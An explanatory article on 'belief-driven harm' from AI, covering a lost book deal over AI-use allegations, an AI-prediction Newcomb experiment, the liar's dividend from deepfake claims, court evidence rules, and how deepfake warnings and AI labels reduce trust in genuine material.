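# Harms caused by beliefs about what AI can do

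## What counts as a harm caused by belief in AI's abilities

People, firms and governments act on what they believe artificial intelligence (AI) can do, and some of those actions do harm. The belief alone can cause the harm, whether or not any AI system has the ability or was involved. In August 2026, for example, the debut novelist Jerry Falade lost a $2 million publishing deal after allegations that he had used AI to write his book. Falade denied it and blamed racial bias. His agents had raised the matter with him while they were offering the book to publishers, and had trusted his assurance. They later told publishers that they could no longer substantiate it and were withdrawing the book, according to People of Color in Tech (2026), which drew on the Guardian's coverage. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the affair as *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations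 Spark Controversy* (2026), on the ground that suspected use of AI led to a concrete harm. Nobody outside the affair can tell whether Falade used AI. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) concludes that the answer is almost irrelevant, because publishers want certainty about a book's rights and even the appearance of AI use removes it.

*Belief-driven harm* is harm that would not have occurred, or would have been smaller, if people had believed something else about AI while what the AI could do and what it did stayed the same. Falade's lost deal is an example. If the publishers had not believed that a chatbot could have produced a novel good enough to win them over, the allegation would have sounded absurd, and the deal would probably have stood. The loss was therefore belief-driven whether or not Falade used a chatbot. Blame is a separate question.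 If Falade did use AI and hid it, the publishers had good reason to withdraw.

### A machine that stays off

Suppose a firm announces a machine that can do the work of every accountant in a city, but never switches it on. Students drop their accounting courses, employers let staff go, and a rival borrows heavily to build its own machine. The announcement and people's belief in it cause all the harm to the students, the staff and the rival's creditors, and that harm is the same whether or not the machine works.

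In April 2025, the US Department of Justice brought a fraud case that resembles the pile of bricks, charging the founder of nate, a shopping app. He had told investors that AI completed the app's purchases, but according to prosecutors, the share it automated was "effectively zero percent". Workers overseas allegedly made the purchases by hand. The founder raised more than $40 million with this claim, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*. If the investors had known what nate's software could do, they would have kept their money, even with the software unchanged.

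A fraud case has no control group, but *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that comes very close to the counterfactual test. It used Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Each participant saw two boxes and could take both or only Box B. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted "only B" and nothing if it had predicted "both". The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always brought in $1 more than taking only Box B. In fact, no AI had predicted anything. Other participants faced the same boxes but were told that a random device had determined what was in Box B.

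In the first study, 41 of 100 people in the AI group gave up the guaranteed dollar, against 26 of 100 in the random group. In the second, the shares were 45% and 42% in two versions of the AI story, and 15.3% in both versions of the random one. Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI group earned between 10.7% and 42.9% less than if everyone had taken both boxes, depending on whether Box B was full or empty. The counterfactual test must also account for the roughly 18% of people across the two studies who gave up the dollar without hearing anything about AI. With them subtracted, belief in AI accounts for a loss of about 6% to 25% of what two-box players would have earned. This is smaller than the headline figure but still a real harm, even though the machine did nothing. The effect was not unique to AI, since in a further study with everyday scenarios, a human expert's supposed prediction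 influenced people somewhat more than an AI's did.

### When the machine is on

Cases are harder to classify when somebody did use the AI and it went wrong. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article because it attributed quotations made up by an AI tool to a real person. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), the site called this a serious failure of its standards and said it had for years covered the risks of relying too much on AI tools.

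A tool that never invents quotations would have prevented the damage, and so would a user who expected invented quotations and checked them against the source. Only the second change matters for the test, so the harm counts as belief-driven, although the belief was not its sole cause. But the user may have known that the tool could invent things and skipped the check to save time. In that case, a truer belief would have changed nothing, and the harm was due to negligence. The published facts do not settle which it was, and this difficulty will be common because the test depends on what the user believed.

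Read loosely, the test also covers far too many cases. People would have avoided any AI system they believed was deadly, so every accident with AI would count as a belief-driven harm. A claim of belief-driven harm should therefore name the belief, who held it, and what they would have believed instead. If the belief was mistaken, the natural substitute is whatever the evidence supported at the time. The Ars Technica case still counts, because the publication's own reporting supported the view that such tools need checking. An accident that nobody had grounds to expect does not count, because people with well-founded beliefs would have suffered it too. If the belief was true, the substitute is not having heard the news.

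### An old idea in sociology

The general idea is centuries old. The sociologists William I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas gave it its best-known form in 1928, in a chapter called *The Methodology of Behavior Study*: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Later writers named this the Thomas theorem. A case at Dannemora prison in New York State prompted the statement. The warden had refused a court's order to send an inmate outside the walls, on the grounds that the man was too dangerous. The inmate had killed several people who habitually talked to themselves in the street, because he saw their lips move and imagined that they were calling him vile names.

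The victims' deaths did not make his belief true. Twenty years later, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) took up the theorem and described beliefs that do become true because people act on them. In Merton's parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent and well run until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, which alarms more depositors, and because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, the rumour is correct by the end of the week. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false picture of the situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that it brings a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to the outcome as proof of having been right all along.

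Naito and Shirado saw a small version of this in their last study, where the supposed AI gave each participant the same fixed prediction five times in a row. When it always predicted "both boxes", more people took both boxes as the rounds went on. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, though the system had not changed. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could have concluded that it was getting better at predicting people's choices.

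Merton's mechanism is narrower than belief-driven harm. The bank's depositors made their belief true, the Dannemora inmate did not, and both did harm.

### True, reasonable, proportionate

People arguing about AI hype and AI alarm tend to conflate three questions: whether a belief was true, whether it was reasonable given the evidence its holder had, and whether the action it led to was proportionate. A belief can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

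True beliefs can do harm. Once the queue outside Merton's bank is long enough, a depositor who thinks the bank will fail is right, has good evidence, and acts sensibly by joining the queue. Together, these depositors ruin a bank that was sound before the run. The alarm over AI and encryption in late 2026 shows how a real discovery can start a rush. The liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake, also depends on people's correct belief that AI can make convincing fakes.

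False beliefs can be harmless. In the experiment with the boxes, participants in the AI groups guessed on average that the AI was right about 62% of the time. Those who took both boxes guessed much the same accuracy as those who left the dollar behind, so they were about as wrong about the AI, but they lost no money because of it.

A false belief may also have been reasonable. Nate's founder allegedly hid the automation rate from investors and most of his employees, and an outsider could have asked fair questions and still received false answers. Conversely, somebody who was certain in 2020, on no particular evidence, that AI would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis before the end of 2026 had a true but unreasonable belief. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician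 at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A high estimate of what AI can do is therefore not necessarily mistaken, and an estimate that was too high one year can be too low the next.

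The experiment can be used to check whether the sacrifice was proportionate to the belief. Some people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and Naito and Shirado avoid calling that irrational. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right. By this reasoning, taking only Box B has an expected value of 3*a* dollars, and taking both has 1 + 3(1 − *a*). The first is larger only if *a* is above two thirds, but the average guess was 62%. Some individuals no doubt guessed higher, but the typical participant's belief did not justify the sacrifice.

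### Weighing a precaution against a loss

Most beliefs about AI come in degrees, and most responses to them are precautions. For simple choices, a standard rule determines whether a precaution is worth taking. The rule comes from weather forecasting, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose a precaution costs C, and the bad event causes a loss of L if nobody has taken the precaution. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × L on average, while the precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. So the precaution is worth taking when *p* is greater than C/L.

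*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour costs the village $60, at $10 each, and losing three sheep costs it $600, at $200 each. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

The same ratio shows what a wrong belief costs. Let C be 10 and L be 100, so that the threshold is again 10%.

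| True risk | Believed risk | What people do | Expected cost | Cost of the best choice | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | take the precaution | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 30% | 2% | nothing | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 15% | 30% | take the precaution | 10 | 10 | 0 |

People who believe the risk is 30% when it is 2% spend 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2, which wastes 8. If they believe it is 2% when it is 30%, they save 10 but bear an expected loss of 30, for a net loss of 20. An error matters here only when the true and believed figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the last row, people overestimate the risk by a factor of two but lose nothing, because both figures are above the threshold.

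Underestimating looks like the worse mistake in this example, but only because the precaution is cheap. A needless precaution can waste at most C, here 10, while a neglected one can waste up to L − C, here 90. If the precaution cost 80 and the loss were still 100, the limits would be 80 and 20, and overestimating would look like the worse mistake.

Both errors have the same form, and researchers studying AI at work model them together. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who each hold a belief about how much a larger AI system's size improves its performance on the task. Workers who overestimate this reduce their own effort and oversight. The paper also cites evidence of the opposite error. In experiments from 2019, with more than 1,400 participants online and more than 56,000 in the field, consumers discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks that seemed to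 need human judgement, even where algorithms often do better than people.

The rule is limited because it assumes that the precaution works completely and that whoever pays C would also suffer L. The second assumption didn't hold in Falade's case, where the publishers dropped the book but he lost the $2 million. Dropping a doubtful book cost them little compared with a dispute over its rights, so even a modest suspicion could justify it from their side.

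### Calibration, false alarms and misses

All of this depends on having the probability about right. *Calibration* is the match between how likely people think something is and how often it turns out true. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. A single event provides very little evidence of whether someone is well calibrated, since a 30% forecast is compatible with both outcomes.

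A *false alarm* is a warning that no event follows, and a *miss* is an event that came without a warning. Roulston and Smith show that a string of false alarms does not prove that the person giving them was badly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated shepherd boy cries wolf whenever he puts the chance of a wolf above 10%, as many as 90% of his warnings will be false alarms if most of his estimates lie just above that threshold, and 45% will be if his estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With the same even spread, waiting until he is at least 50% sure would cut false alarms to a quarter of his warnings, but the share of wolves that arrive unannounced would rise from 1% to 25%. If a sheep is worth $200 and an hour's running costs $10, the village would lose more in sheep than it would save in running.

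False alarms alone are therefore not evidence of *overreaction*, a response whose burden exceeds what the evidence available at the time could justify. Misses do not prove complacency either. The record can also be misleading. In a footnote, Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. If the villagers run up the hill and the noise scares off a real wolf before anyone sees it, the boy's warning is recorded as a false alarm.

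## Dismissing real evidence as AI-made

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or sound recording that a computer has altered or invented. Warnings about deepfakes can help people escape blame, because once the public knows that AI can produce convincing fakes, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is one. Law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called this advantage the *liar's dividend* in *Deep Fakes*. This harms people who needed the truth, such as voters who keep a corrupt official in office or a victim whose only proof was the video.

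Chesney and Citron considered the liar's dividend different in kind from the other harms they surveyed because it requires no fake. In the other harms, somebody uses a fake to convince people that an invented event happened. They also distinguished the liar's dividend from a related trick, in which the accused produces altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation. They thought that trick risky because an expert may expose the forgery. Calling a real recording fake takes one sentence and creates no forgery for an expert to expose.

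Calling a recording a deepfake, unlike simply denying what it contains, explains why the recording exists, but the explanation is plausible only to people who believe AI can make such recordings. The excuse is older than the technology. In 2017, the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *The Liar's Dividend*). Belief in AI's abilities is therefore responsible only for any persuasiveness it adds to the excuse.

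### Why an empty denial can work

Suppose a video shows a politician taking a bribe, and the politician says it is a deepfake. Guilty and innocent politicians would both say this, so the denial is not evidence either way, and a careful viewer is left with what she already believed about how many such videos are fake.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. Let *s* be the share of such videos that the viewer believes to be fake, *i* the chance that an innocent person would deny the video, and *g* the chance that a guilty person would. After a denial, the chance that the accused is innocent is

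*s* × *i* / (*s* × *i* + (1 − *s*) × *g*).

If everyone denies, *i* and *g* are both 1 and the result is *s*. If 1% of such videos are fake and viewers know it, they put the chance that the politician is innocent at 1%. If they believe the share is 20%, they put that chance at 20%. The politician's denial is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what viewers believe about AI fakes.

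Suppose a voter sees a thousand such videos, ten of them fake, and abandons a politician only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt. If she knows the true share of fakes, she is 99% sure each time and abandons all thousand politicians. If she believes that 200 are fake, she is only 80% sure and abandons nobody, so 990 guilty politicians keep her vote along with the ten innocent ones. She could also make the opposite mistake. If 200 of the videos are fake and she believes that only ten are, 200 innocent politicians lose her vote. As with precautions, small errors may have no effect. If ten are fake and she believes the share is 5%, she is still 95% sure and abandons all thousand, so the guilty politicians gain nothing from the lie.

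Chesney and Citron argued that the dividend grows in proportion to success in educating the public about deepfakes. In this model, the effect depends on what people are taught. Teaching them that convincing fakes exist raises *s* from near zero, which helps liars. Teaching them how rare fakes are among recordings of a given kind would bring 20% back towards 1%. (The next section covers how general warnings affect trust in all material.) But if a fifth of such videos really are fake, even fully informed viewers will give a guilty politician a 20% chance of being innocent. Only evidence about the particular recording can remove that part of the dividend.

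The chance that a video is fake also depends on which videos count as "such videos". Hany Farid, who specialises in detecting doctored media, thinks that about half of what large audiences see online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Someone who applies that figure to footage from a police officer's body camera, which has a known source and a record of who has handled it, will probably overestimate the chance of fakery by a wide margin, even if Farid is right about online media.

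If half of guilty people confess or stay silent while every innocent person denies the accusation, a denial is some evidence of innocence. It raises the chance that the person is innocent from 1% to about 2% for viewers who believe 1% of the videos are fake, and from 20% to 33% for those who believe 20% are. A confession lowers the chance to zero, because in this model no innocent person confesses. Falsely calling a video fake therefore looks much more effective when compared with an apology than with a plain "I didn't do it", so how to interpret the experiments depends on which comparison they make.

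### Experiments with politicians' excuses

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some then saw a response the researchers wrote for the politician. One version appealed to general uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true these days. The researchers drew on statements like one from Spain's foreign minister, who responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. The other version blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

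Both versions of the misinformation claim worked against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either claim. When the researchers repeated the experiment in late 2022, the figures were 58% and about 49%. Opposition also fell among supporters of the other party, whom the researchers had expected to be unmoved or hostile.

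When the evidence was a video, by contrast, calling it a deepfake brought no detectable gain over silence in three of four tests. The exception was the version that blamed opponents, in the November 2022 experiment. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021, so growing awareness may have contributed to this result. But the experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and it recruited participants through a different company. Schiff and colleagues could not say which of these differences mattered.

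The reassuring result for video has a drawback. If genuine video is this persuasive, an innocent person gains little by truthfully calling a fake video fake, as Schiff and colleagues point out.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that politicians can't discredit real videos by calling them fake. Deepfakes had become more realistic and more widely discussed, and participants in the earlier research had found half of its videos somewhat familiar, which may have made them harder to discredit. In early 2024 the researchers showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement, written by the researchers,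 in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated when the politician had said it was.

| Experiment | Evidence shown | Claim of fakery compared with | Gain for the politician |
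|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, four studies combined | text | silence | 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations |
| Schiff and colleagues, two studies | video | silence | none detected in three of four tests, 0.14 standard deviations in the fourth |
| Schiff and colleagues, one study | text | apology | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Schiff and colleagues, same study | text | plain denial | 0.06 standard deviations, small enough to be chance |
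| Grohmann and colleagues | video | apology | 1.22 points out of seven, roughly one standard deviation |

(A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists regard an effect of 0.2 as medium.)

The German result is by far the largest in the table, but it is the least informative about AI. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work admits something that bears directly on their competence and reliability, which the leadership scale measured. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point effect, about a sixth, came from the belief that the video was fake. The rest may largely reflect the damage done by confessing, which politicians could avoid by denying everything even before AI existed.

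That sixth is a rough estimate. The researchers assigned the statements at random but not the belief, so some participants may have doubted the video because they already thought well of the politician, which would make 0.20 too high. They also measured the belief with a single question, and a noisy measure tends to make this kind of estimate too low. One result suggests that doubt was widespread even without a lie. For one of the two clips, people who had just read the politician's admission and apology were still undecided on average about whether the video was real, rating it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated".

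Grohmann and colleagues compared deepfake claims with apologies because, before deepfakes, politicians customarily apologized for a damning video. That comparison is sensible for a politician deciding what to say, and it shows that lying works better. Measuring how much of the benefit comes from AI would require comparing a deepfake claim with a plain denial of the same video, or keeping the claim fixed and changing what viewers believe about how common deepfakes are. Neither team did either. Schiff and colleagues came closest by including a plain denial in their experiments, but that comparison used text and found no significant difference. They acknowledged that liars may benefit no more today than they always did, although plain denials may also have become more effective now that people expect fakes.

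Their text results have another weakness as evidence about AI. The politician called the written report false and misleading, and alleged a deepfake only in the video versions. People can make up a news story without AI, so the strongest evidence for the liar's dividend comes from the case where beliefs about AI matter least. Calling genuine video a deepfake does depend on those beliefs, but the evidence that it works is weak in the experiments up to 2022 and somewhat better in 2024, though with an unhelpful comparison. If people now believe that fakes are more common than they did then, the model predicts a larger dividend.

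It's also unclear why the lie raises support. In three of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, claims of misinformation raised support without reliably reducing belief in the scandal. In a later experiment, the researchers asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% of people who saw no response agreed, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a claim of misinformation. So the lie probably works partly by making people doubt the scandal, but some voters may just like a politician who fights back.

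General trust in the media was no lower after a false claim of misinformation than after silence, but it was already low: only 23% to 33% of people who saw no response trusted the media. In the experiment with apologies, trust was lower after the false claim than after an apology, but it was almost as low after a plain denial. This is probably because a politician who apologises confirms the reporting and so raises trust. Grohmann and colleagues also found no significant effect on media trust. All of these participants saw one or two claims in one sitting, so the results are weak evidence about a public that hears such claims every week.

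Fact checks showed some promise as a remedy. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's claim with a fact check rejecting it, and the gain in support disappeared, though it had been only 0.08 standard deviations to begin with. In the model, the fact check lowers people's estimate of the chance that this particular report is fake without changing their views about fakes in general.

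### False claims and vague ones

Outside the laboratory, a clear case of the liar's dividend requires a specific recording, a claim that it is AI-made, and good reason to think it is genuine. An Ontario court dealt with such a case in 2025. In *R. v. Medow*, it accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, because nothing supported them. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the ruling. The existence of the technology was not enough reason to doubt the footage, and the court did not need forensic proof that every frame was authentic.

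French president Emmanuel Macron's remarks in October 2026 look similar, but he did not point to a specific recording. Four days after riots in France on October 17, he accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery and false narratives about the unrest. The commentary *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) complains that he did not identify the images. He may well have been right about some of them, since real violence and invented pictures can circulate together after a riot. But nobody can check the accusation without knowing which images he meant, so it cannot count as a false claim about real evidence. It can still do some of the same damage, because viewers who accept it have no way to limit their doubt to the fakes.

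People sometimes call a recording fake even when it does not incriminate them. Schiff and colleagues mention that an allegation that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup. The president's opponents gained from that doubt. The coup shows that such an allegation can have serious consequences when people already suspect the authorities of hiding something.

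### Deepfake claims in court

Courts can deal with an unsupported denial better than voters can, because they can demand a reason and punish a lawyer who has none. In US federal courts, a party who offers a video must first show that it is authentic, but Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the video is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who knows the recording can meet this standard.

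The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for recordings that the opposing party calls deepfakes. The party alleging fabrication must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI made all or part of the item. Calling it a deepfake is not enough, and the other side does not have to prove in advance that its recordings are real. If the challenger meets that standard, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who vouches for it will then usually not be enough, since a good deepfake could have fooled the witness too. The challenger must also normally give notice before the trial, so that the claim does not come as a surprise in front of the jury.

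This undermines the liar's dividend, which depends on denials working without evidence. A guilty defendant can still say that the video is fake, but saying so no longer forces the other side to spend money disproving it. The requirement also makes it harder for innocent people to challenge a real deepfake. They must find some evidence of fabrication before the court will inquire, and a better fake leaves less evidence. The draft asks for less than proof at this first step, but someone who cannot afford a forensic expert may still be unable to meet the requirement.

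A lawyer might tell the jury that nobody can believe anything they see any more, rather than dispute a particular video. In the model, this is an attempt to raise *s* for every recording at once. The committee thinks existing rules can handle it, and its draft note on the liar's dividend cites two cases that had nothing to do with modern AI. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily somebody can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, and the court then reversed the judgment. Politicians rarely face a penalty like that for an unfounded denial.

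The Canadian Judicial Council now offers judges similar advice in non-binding guidance, which uses the names "deepfake defence" and "liar's dividend" for challenges to genuine evidence. According to Lee, a Canadian lawyer, the guidance is that judges should decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, rather than accept them merely because the technology exists or brush them aside. This approach gives more weight to records of who has held a recording, and to cross-examination of the people who made it, than to how real it looks. That seems wise if OpenAI is right that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfake evidence, a warning reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

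In a survey of US federal judges, only 15 (1.6%) reported having faced a deepfake issue, out of 931 according to IBTimes UK. The survey counts disputes, so it would miss any deepfake that nobody challenged. It is better evidence about the liar's dividend, which by definition requires somebody to claim openly that real evidence is fake, and it suggests that the deepfake defence was still rare in federal courtrooms.

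Partly because of that survey, the committee decided in May 2026 that an amendment on deepfakes was not warranted for now. It planned to refine the draft and keep it in reserve so that it could act quickly if deepfake cases arose. This is an easy precaution against a harm of unknown size, though somewhat slower than it sounds, because the committee had already worked on the text at six meetings and had "prepared, but not approved" it. The committee also held back a separate draft, Rule 707, which would apply the reliability tests for expert witnesses to openly acknowledged AI output. Public comments on that draft had been mixed, and the committee wanted to hear from technical experts first.

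LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, says in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary. By early November neither rule looked close to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

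## General distrust of genuine images, recordings and news

People can doubt a genuine recording even when no politician is trying to discredit it. In a case reported in 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off the squad. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", according to *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022).

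*General distrust* is lower belief in all material, true and false alike. It can arise without anyone lying, if people think that anything they see could be fabricated. It is easy to mistake for *discernment*, which is the difference between how often people accept true items and how often they accept false ones. Someone who rejects everything is never fooled, but has no discernment because they reject true items as often as false ones. Software can have the same problem. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested programs that look for AI-manipulated video, and one program caught every fake because it called every clip fake.

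### A thousand videos

Suppose people come across 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake. Before they hear a warning about deepfakes, they accept 90% of the real videos and 40% of the fakes. Afterwards they accept 80% and 30%. They now reject five more fakes, but also 95 more genuine videos. Their discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is still 50 points. The share of fakes among the videos they accept falls only slightly, from 2.3% to 1.9%.

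The same warning does better where fakes are more common:

| Fakes among 1,000 videos | Extra fakes rejected | Extra genuine videos rejected | Genuine videos lost per fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 95 | 19 |
| 200 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 800 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

The last column also shows how much more harm believing a fake must do than rejecting a genuine video for the warning to be worth giving. With 50 fakes, it must do more than 19 times as much.

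Whether it is worse to believe a fake or to dismiss something genuine depends on the situation. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*). A habit of doubt would have been dangerous in that case, because ignoring a genuine picture of a broken bridge could have killed people. Doubt is safer for an accountant who gets a video message from the boss asking for an urgent transfer, since believing a fake could be ruinous and checking takes one phone call.

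### What warnings do to belief in true material

In 2020, Ternovski and colleagues showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake version. Some of the clips, chosen at random, appeared below a warning that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and suspicion of the genuine recording by 0.73 points. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the warning helped people tell the recordings apart.

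In the second experiment, 1,925 people saw a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. The share who correctly answered that Romney had once supported access to abortion also fell by 14.1 percentage points with the warning.

This is good evidence about the immediate effect of a blunt warning, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. The warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers could reasonably have taken it as a comment on that clip, and the researchers asked their questions within the same survey. They caution against concluding that every kind of information about deepfakes makes people disbelieve real videos.

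Van der Meer and colleagues found a similar effect for written news in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023). They had 1,305 Americans read a short article and then rate the credibility of four true headlines. People who had read that misinformation is everywhere gave lower ratings than people who had read about the restoration of a painting. Compared with the painting article, a false article followed by a fact check did not lower ratings, and a message explaining that people see relatively little misinformation neither lowered nor raised them. The experiment used only true headlines, so it could not show whether the warning also helped people reject false ones, and it dealt with misinformation in general rather than AI.

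*Striking the balance between fake and real* (2023) found that misinformation warnings had no overall effect on how well people told accurate information from false information. Whether the warnings also reduced belief in accurate information depended on how much people already trusted the media. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) studied generative AI and found that information about the technology made news less believable.

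Deepfakes might also cause distrust directly, without any warning about them, but the evidence for this is thinner. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) used a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump before the video reveals that a comedian is doing the voice. They showed 2,005 people in Britain either the whole video or a shortened version that stopped before the reveal. Only about 16% believed that Obama had said it, and the reveal had no detectable effect on that share. But the shortened versions left more people unsure, with 35% to 37% answering "don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal.

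People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. But the estimated effect of the shortened videos on trust through uncertainty was only 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The researchers assigned the videos at random but not the uncertainty, and every participant saw a deepfake, so the experiment could not compare them with people who had seen none. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a small experiment with 100 people, did include such a comparison. One group watched AI-generated videos and the other watched human-made ones before both watched human-made videos. Seeing the realistic AI videos first disrupted people's confidence in the authentic ones.

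People who lose some trust in news may still use it more. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports a field experiment in which randomly chosen readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung saw how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, but their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations. Apparently, the readers came to value a careful source slightly more. But they already had a newspaper they were willing to use, and a similar message could have a worse effect on people who don't.

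### Labels that say "AI-generated"

A label is narrower than a warning because it applies to one item. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first of two experiments, labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of its accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for labeling it as false.

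The AI label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, so it had no clear effect on how well readers told them apart. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines when the researchers wrongly applied it to them. Readers' beliefs caused that drop, since no AI had written those headlines.

The second experiment helps to explain the penalty. The label had no significant effect on participants who read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It did affect participants who read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and it affected those who got no explanation about as much. Without an explanation, then, people seem to have assumed that no journalist was involved.

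The labels raised doubt only about the headlines that carried them. Participants rated unlabelled headlines about the same whether or not they had seen labels on others, and their trust in the news did not change. A little doubt about accuracy may also have little practical effect. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which messages were just as persuasive with the label as without it.

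### Suspicion between people

When people suspect that a personal message is AI-generated, they also distrust the person who sent it. The Reuters Institute, a centre for research on journalism, describes people who run articles through AI detectors and post the resulting percentages on social media to shame the writers. Some writers now add typos on purpose to look human.

Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied the short replies that messaging programs suggest. People who used these suggestions communicated faster and in more positive language, and their partners felt closer to them. But people who suspected their partner of using the suggestions judged that partner more harshly. The bad impression may have caused some of the suspicion, since a cold partner can sound like a machine.

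McCray, Ağaoğlu and colleagues showed 817 American adults professional-looking profile pictures, some real and some made by AI, and told some viewers that AI had made the picture. Viewers rated pictures lower when they were told this, even though they rated the AI pictures higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. The lower ratings therefore cannot have come from how the AI pictures looked.

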